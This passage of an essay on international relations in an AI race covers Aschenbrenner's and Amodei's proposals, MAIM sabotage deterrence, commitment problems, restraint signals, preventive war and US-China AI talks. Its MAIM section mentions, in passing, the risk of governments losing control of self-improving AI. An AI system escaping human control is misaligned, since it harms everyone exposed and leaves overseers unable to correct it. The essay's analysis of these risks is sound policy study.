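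The Baruch Plan is a better guide to what a well-meaning leading state might offer. The United States proposed it to prevent a nuclear arms race, but it would have been one of the largest transfers of authority from states to an international body ever attempted. The Soviet Union, the main US rival, still thought it was a bad deal.

### What advocates of a democratic lead propose

Aschenbrenner's programme resembles the Baruch Plan in some ways, but the winner would keep its superintelligence. In *The Project*, a 2024 chapter of Situational Awareness, he proposes that a close alliance of democracies build superintelligence together, modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. The alliance would then make an offer to a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies. These countries would give up their own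 superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dangerous uses. In return, they would share the peaceful benefits, and the alliance would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. He hopes this would bring them under "a US-led umbrella for the post-superintelligence world order".

In another chapter, Situational Awareness proposes an offer to China and other adversaries. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules.

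In terms of the four types, this is a revolutionary programme with a limited scope, because it would leave governments and presumably borders alone. The Bush doctrine was nearly the reverse. It accepted the distribution of power but aimed to change how other countries were governed.

Aschenbrenner models his proposal on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he says ultimately rests on American military power. But the Soviet Union helped draft the 1968 treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers from more than one camp. His proposal would put a single coalition at the top, and other states would have little to rely on except its promise to protect them. He admits that anyone who held such power would face a "terrible temptation" to use it, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition would be enough to restrain them.

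Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he hoped that democracies could "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage" and perhaps bring about an "eternal 1991". His proposal is closer to the revolutionary corner than Aschenbrenner's plan, because it also aims to spread a form of government. 1991 is an odd model, because the period it began led within a dozen years to the behaviour that puzzled Jervis.

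Amodei's more recent proposals put more weight on slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI companies should limit how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. It calls for placing outside evaluators in each company and for coordination among companies in democracies and, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Amodei still wants the United States to stay ahead. According to Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

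Taken alone, the September plan looks reformist because it would add new rules while keeping the leading countries in their current order. But if AI progress is fast enough, a lead of the same number of months could become a much larger gap in power. A programme meant only to preserve its country's existing lead can then change the distribution of power.

Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. A large enough American lead would presumably put the United States in the same position towards China, so the case for preferring one country's lead depends on how the two governments would behave. It is reasonable to fear a dictatorship with such power more, since it has fewer internal checks and could use AI to entrench its rule. But Jervis's revisionist hegemon was a democracy,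 and its belief in democracy was part of what made it revisionist.

A benevolent aim does not make any of these programmes less revisionist, because the four types are defined by what a state wants to change, not why. According to Jervis, Bush and his colleagues sincerely believed that spreading democracy was in nearly everyone's interest. Good intentions may affect which changes a leader seeks and how many countries willingly accept them. The forum post *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026) gives an extreme example. It expects the winner of the AI race to establish something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, and hopes the winner would respect other countries' sovereignty except on military matters and the building of more powerful AI. Such a winner might be kind and popular, but it would have ended other states' right to defend themselves, which is a more radical change than anything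 Bush attempted.

### What governments say they want

Official statements are less sweeping. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also proposed exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules and standards. The plan is mainly about staying ahead and spreading American technology, with little about what the country would do with an overwhelming lead.

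China published its own global action plan the same month, calling for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI, and the government proposed a new world organisation for the purpose. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects such regulation to hurt the United States more than China, and accuses China of having long ignored the inconvenient parts of trade agreements. In terms of the four types, the Chinese plan is openly reformist, but it may also be what a country in second place would propose, since rules that slow everyone down tend to hurt the leader most. Each country might well make some of the other's arguments if their positions were reversed.

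Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion also warned against assuming that the United States and China are pursuing AGI in the same way. American companies often emphasise frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy focuses more on spreading AI through existing industries. That might mean China is less interested in a decisive lead, or only that it has chosen a strategy that suits its strengths.

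How a government uses a small advantage might reveal more than what it says, but even actions can be hard to interpret. Suppose an American company's AI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and the company told the US government first. The government might then move its most sensitive networks to safer standards, brief a close ally and ask the company to keep the methods secret.

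All of this would be equally consistent with a government that wanted to protect everyone's communications and one that hoped to read other countries' secrets for as long as it could. A public warning would be slight evidence that the government wanted to protect communications, because it would give rivals a reason to switch sooner to safer standards. But if the warning came from the company, it would be only indirect evidence of what the government wanted. Better evidence, such as whether American agencies had used the weaknesses against foreign governments, would normally stay classified for years.

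## What would rivals do, and could the leader reassure them?

A rival government could not wait for such evidence to become public. It would have to act while the leader's aims were still unclear and while it could still interfere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects.

### Why rivals might turn to sabotage

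Their argument begins with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The first state to complete such a recursion might gain "subnuclear dominance", which would let it subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance too.

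A rival would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the leader lost control of its AI, and would be at the leader's mercy if the leader kept control. The rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether the leader is careful or reckless. Even a leader that was content with the international order could provoke the same response as one that meant to overturn it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also doubt that the leader would be careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They think officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of the AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Other countries would share that risk without any say in it.

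They also think sabotage would be fairly easy. The most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which no state can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could interfere during construction. A rival could start with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this would have little reason to bid for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for this kind of deterrence, and they think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

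The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation, but under MAIM the rival would strike first, to disable a project before it succeeded.

The standoff could easily turn into a wider conflict, so the proposal includes measures to keep it stable. Each side would make clear what it would respond to and how, and would build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Governments would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, because threats might not deter them.

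Finally, neither side would try to make its AI projects invulnerable. This restraint is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both remained exposed to retaliation. The standoff is meant to be temporary and to give states a reason to develop better ways of checking on one another.

If this is right, Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then offer rivals a deal has a serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would notice a huge American superintelligence project and act before Washington was ready to dictate terms.

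### Would the threats work?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described.

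The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China would carry out serious sabotage and the United States would not back down. The threat could therefore fail even if China was willing to act on it. That outcome would not necessarily lead to a world war, since the United States might repair the damage and carry on.

One difficulty for rivals is knowing when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a leader could add computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this problem in a March 2025 commentary. They warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the passage.

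Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research is a usable threshold, and that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja also think fully automated AI research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

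The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly reassuring. A power grid failure is obvious, but a company can automate its research privately and gradually. If AI did half of a company's research one year and nearly all of it the next, a foreign government might struggle to tell when the company had crossed the line.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The RAND commentary added that a state would lose about as much by halting its programme to avoid sabotage as by continuing and being sabotaged. The threat might therefore give a state little reason to stop.

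Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would reveal its hostile intentions if it refused to negotiate. This is a reasonable reply, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that under MAIM no state would dare to attempt a monopoly. Delay could still matter a great deal, since a six-month setback would put a leader with only a three-month lead behind.

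The RAND researchers' other major worry is escalation. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Mazarr fears that the policy would commit both sides to starting a war on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous under any policy. They argue that without a ladder of limited responses, a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war.

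MAIM probably did not create the danger, but the case for sabotage assumes that a rival can recognise a bid for dominance. From abroad, such a bid might look much like ordinary competition between companies.

### Why a promise might not be enough

A leader could try to avoid sabotage by promising not to exploit its advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. International relations scholars call this a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise not to exploit power it will hold later.

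Suppose two states are competing over benefits worth 100 in total, of which 10 are available now and 90 will come later. The weaker state thinks that if it goes to war now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning everything and will suffer damage worth 10. It therefore expects 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting. If it waits, the stronger state can give it at most 10 now and, once dominant, can keep the other 90.

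| The weaker state's situation | Value of war now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The leader will certainly dominate, and its promises are not credible | 30 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| The leader can guarantee it 20 later | 30 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| There is a 40% chance of domination, and otherwise it keeps 36 later | 30 | 10 + (0.6 × 36) = 31.6 |

In the first case the weaker state fights. If the leader also lost 10 in a war, the two would lose 20 together, so both would be better off with a deal that gave the weaker state 35 and the leader 65. The leader might sincerely want such a deal, but it would have to hand over most of the weaker state's share after it had become strong enough to refuse, so the weaker state could not rely on the deal.

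A credible guarantee of 20 would make waiting as good as war for the weaker state, and anything above 20 would make it better. Uncertainty about whether the leader will ever become dominant can also prevent war. In the third case, it is enough to make the weaker state wait without any guarantee. With these numbers, the weaker state would fight only if it thought domination was more than about 44 percent likely.

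Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that a rival might be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that gave each of these a 75 percent chance, given the ones before, would think domination about 42 percent likely and, in their example, would narrowly prefer to wait. Even modest reassurance might therefore prevent a war, though a small piece of alarming news could provoke one.

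### How could a leader show restraint?

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a strategy of showing rivals that the United States would not threaten their survival even if it could. They discuss two broad ways to make this believable: costly signals and foreclosure guarantees.

A costly signal is an action that would harm a state with bad intentions, or that would make a state suffer if it later behaved badly. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, accepting that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. Congress could increase that damage by insisting on a say before any first strike, including a covert one.

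In Patell and Guest's formal model, such a promise restrains an aggressive leader only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination was worth 60 to the leader and the penalty was 10, it would still gain 50. Spending money now to show good intentions works even less well. A leader that spent 10 to look peaceful would have lost the 10 whatever it did next, so it would still gain 60 by dominating. An aggressive leader would be willing to pay to look peaceful long enough to avoid a war.

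Costly signals are also weaker because the leader's power will change and its intentions may change too. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country with a vastly larger economy, and a country that no longer needed trading partners might care less about its reputation. A new president might want different things, or the same president might become more ambitious once domination was within reach. A rival could correctly judge that the current American government was peaceful and still fear a future government that would have much more power.

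A penalty that does not depend on reputation might work better. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, with the host agreeing to seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But the potential loss would have to be very large, and a dominant United States might be able to take the chips back by force.

Foreclosure guarantees would go further by removing the leader's option to attack. The leader might build AI systems that could not design the most threatening weapons, or that would refuse to no matter who asked. A rival that was sure of this would not have to fear the leader's intentions, present or future.

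Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse so reliably. A rival would also need to check that the leader had no secret systems, and that each generation of AI passed the restriction on to the next. Even harmless-looking research could produce inventions with military uses. A leader that solved all these problems would have given up much of its decisive advantage, which may be why rivals would find such a guarantee convincing and why the leader would be unlikely to offer it.

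Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival was certain that the United States would become dominant, but more feasible if the rival was realistically uncertain. However, a rival might take special rules for weapons designed by AI as a sign that such weapons were on the way, so a government that wanted to reassure others would have to be careful about how it announced its restraint.

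### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr recommends combining restraint with better protection. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one state could seize control. On that view, threats of sabotage are a dangerous response to a situation that will probably not arise.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make its AI industry and wider society hard to cripple, by dispersing and defending data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing to work through disruptions. Mazarr compares this resilience to a secure second strike, which kept the peace in the Cold War by making a first strike pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy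 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

In the example above, resilience lowers the value of war rather than raising the value of waiting, as restraint does. If better protection cut the weaker state's chance of success from 40 to 20 percent, war would be worth only 10, the same as waiting without any guarantee.

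This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. If AI progress is gradual and the two countries stay close, Mazarr's plan looks safer, because neither has much reason to attack and protection guards against mistakes. If one country is about to pull far ahead, protecting its data centres could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and would take away its rival's milder ways of stopping it. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends largely on how fast AI develops and whether each government can judge that speed.

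### How likely is preventive war?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing is also a case for expecting war. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack before it is finished. An American project could avoid this danger only under one of three conditions:

- Rivals have not grasped what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the United States has less reason to race.
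- The United States can keep the project secret. This is unlikely, because it would need so much power, equipment and staff.
- Rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is too close for the United States to spare any time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. That seems optimistic. A state that valued racing alone at more than 10 would face the prisoner's dilemma that *Roadmap to a Roadmap* describes.

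They also cite a war game in which the states that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence, since players do not have to live with the results. The rest of the argument depends on its opening assumption. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, rivals have much less to fear. But rivals would act on their own beliefs, and they might doubt that deterrence will survive.

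Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that war requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. Major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, since everyone can see how much damage they would do. Small attacks that a government can deny are harder to deter. China might not want to stop American progress, since it could let American companies do the pioneering work, copy the results and try to make better use of them. Still, Mueller notes that desperate states sometimes start disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941.

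Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the programme. Citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to lead to war.

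China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues. The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that governments are much more willing to attack a weaker state's programme than a great power's. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but it did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s or the Chinese one in the 1960s, though it seriously considered attacking China's. A deliberate war between the United States and China over AI therefore seems unlikely for now, while espionage and deniable sabotage seem considerably more likely. That could change quickly if one country began to pull far ahead.

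The first attack might also come from the leader. Mueller, again citing Burdette and Demelash, notes that a state that already had AGI might strike its competitors to keep its advantage. It could call this a defence of the status quo, but few rivals would agree.

### What have the United States and China promised?

The two governments have begun to discuss these dangers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

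Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while in China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

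These assurances mostly concern accidents and loss of control. They do little to address the rival's other fear, that a state could keep its AI firmly under human control and use it to dominate everyone else. Neither government appears to have promised not to exploit a decisive lead, or to have offered inspections that would make such a promise believable. The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. If a data centre failed mysteriously, the two governments could use the channel to discuss whether the cause was an accident or an attack before either retaliated.
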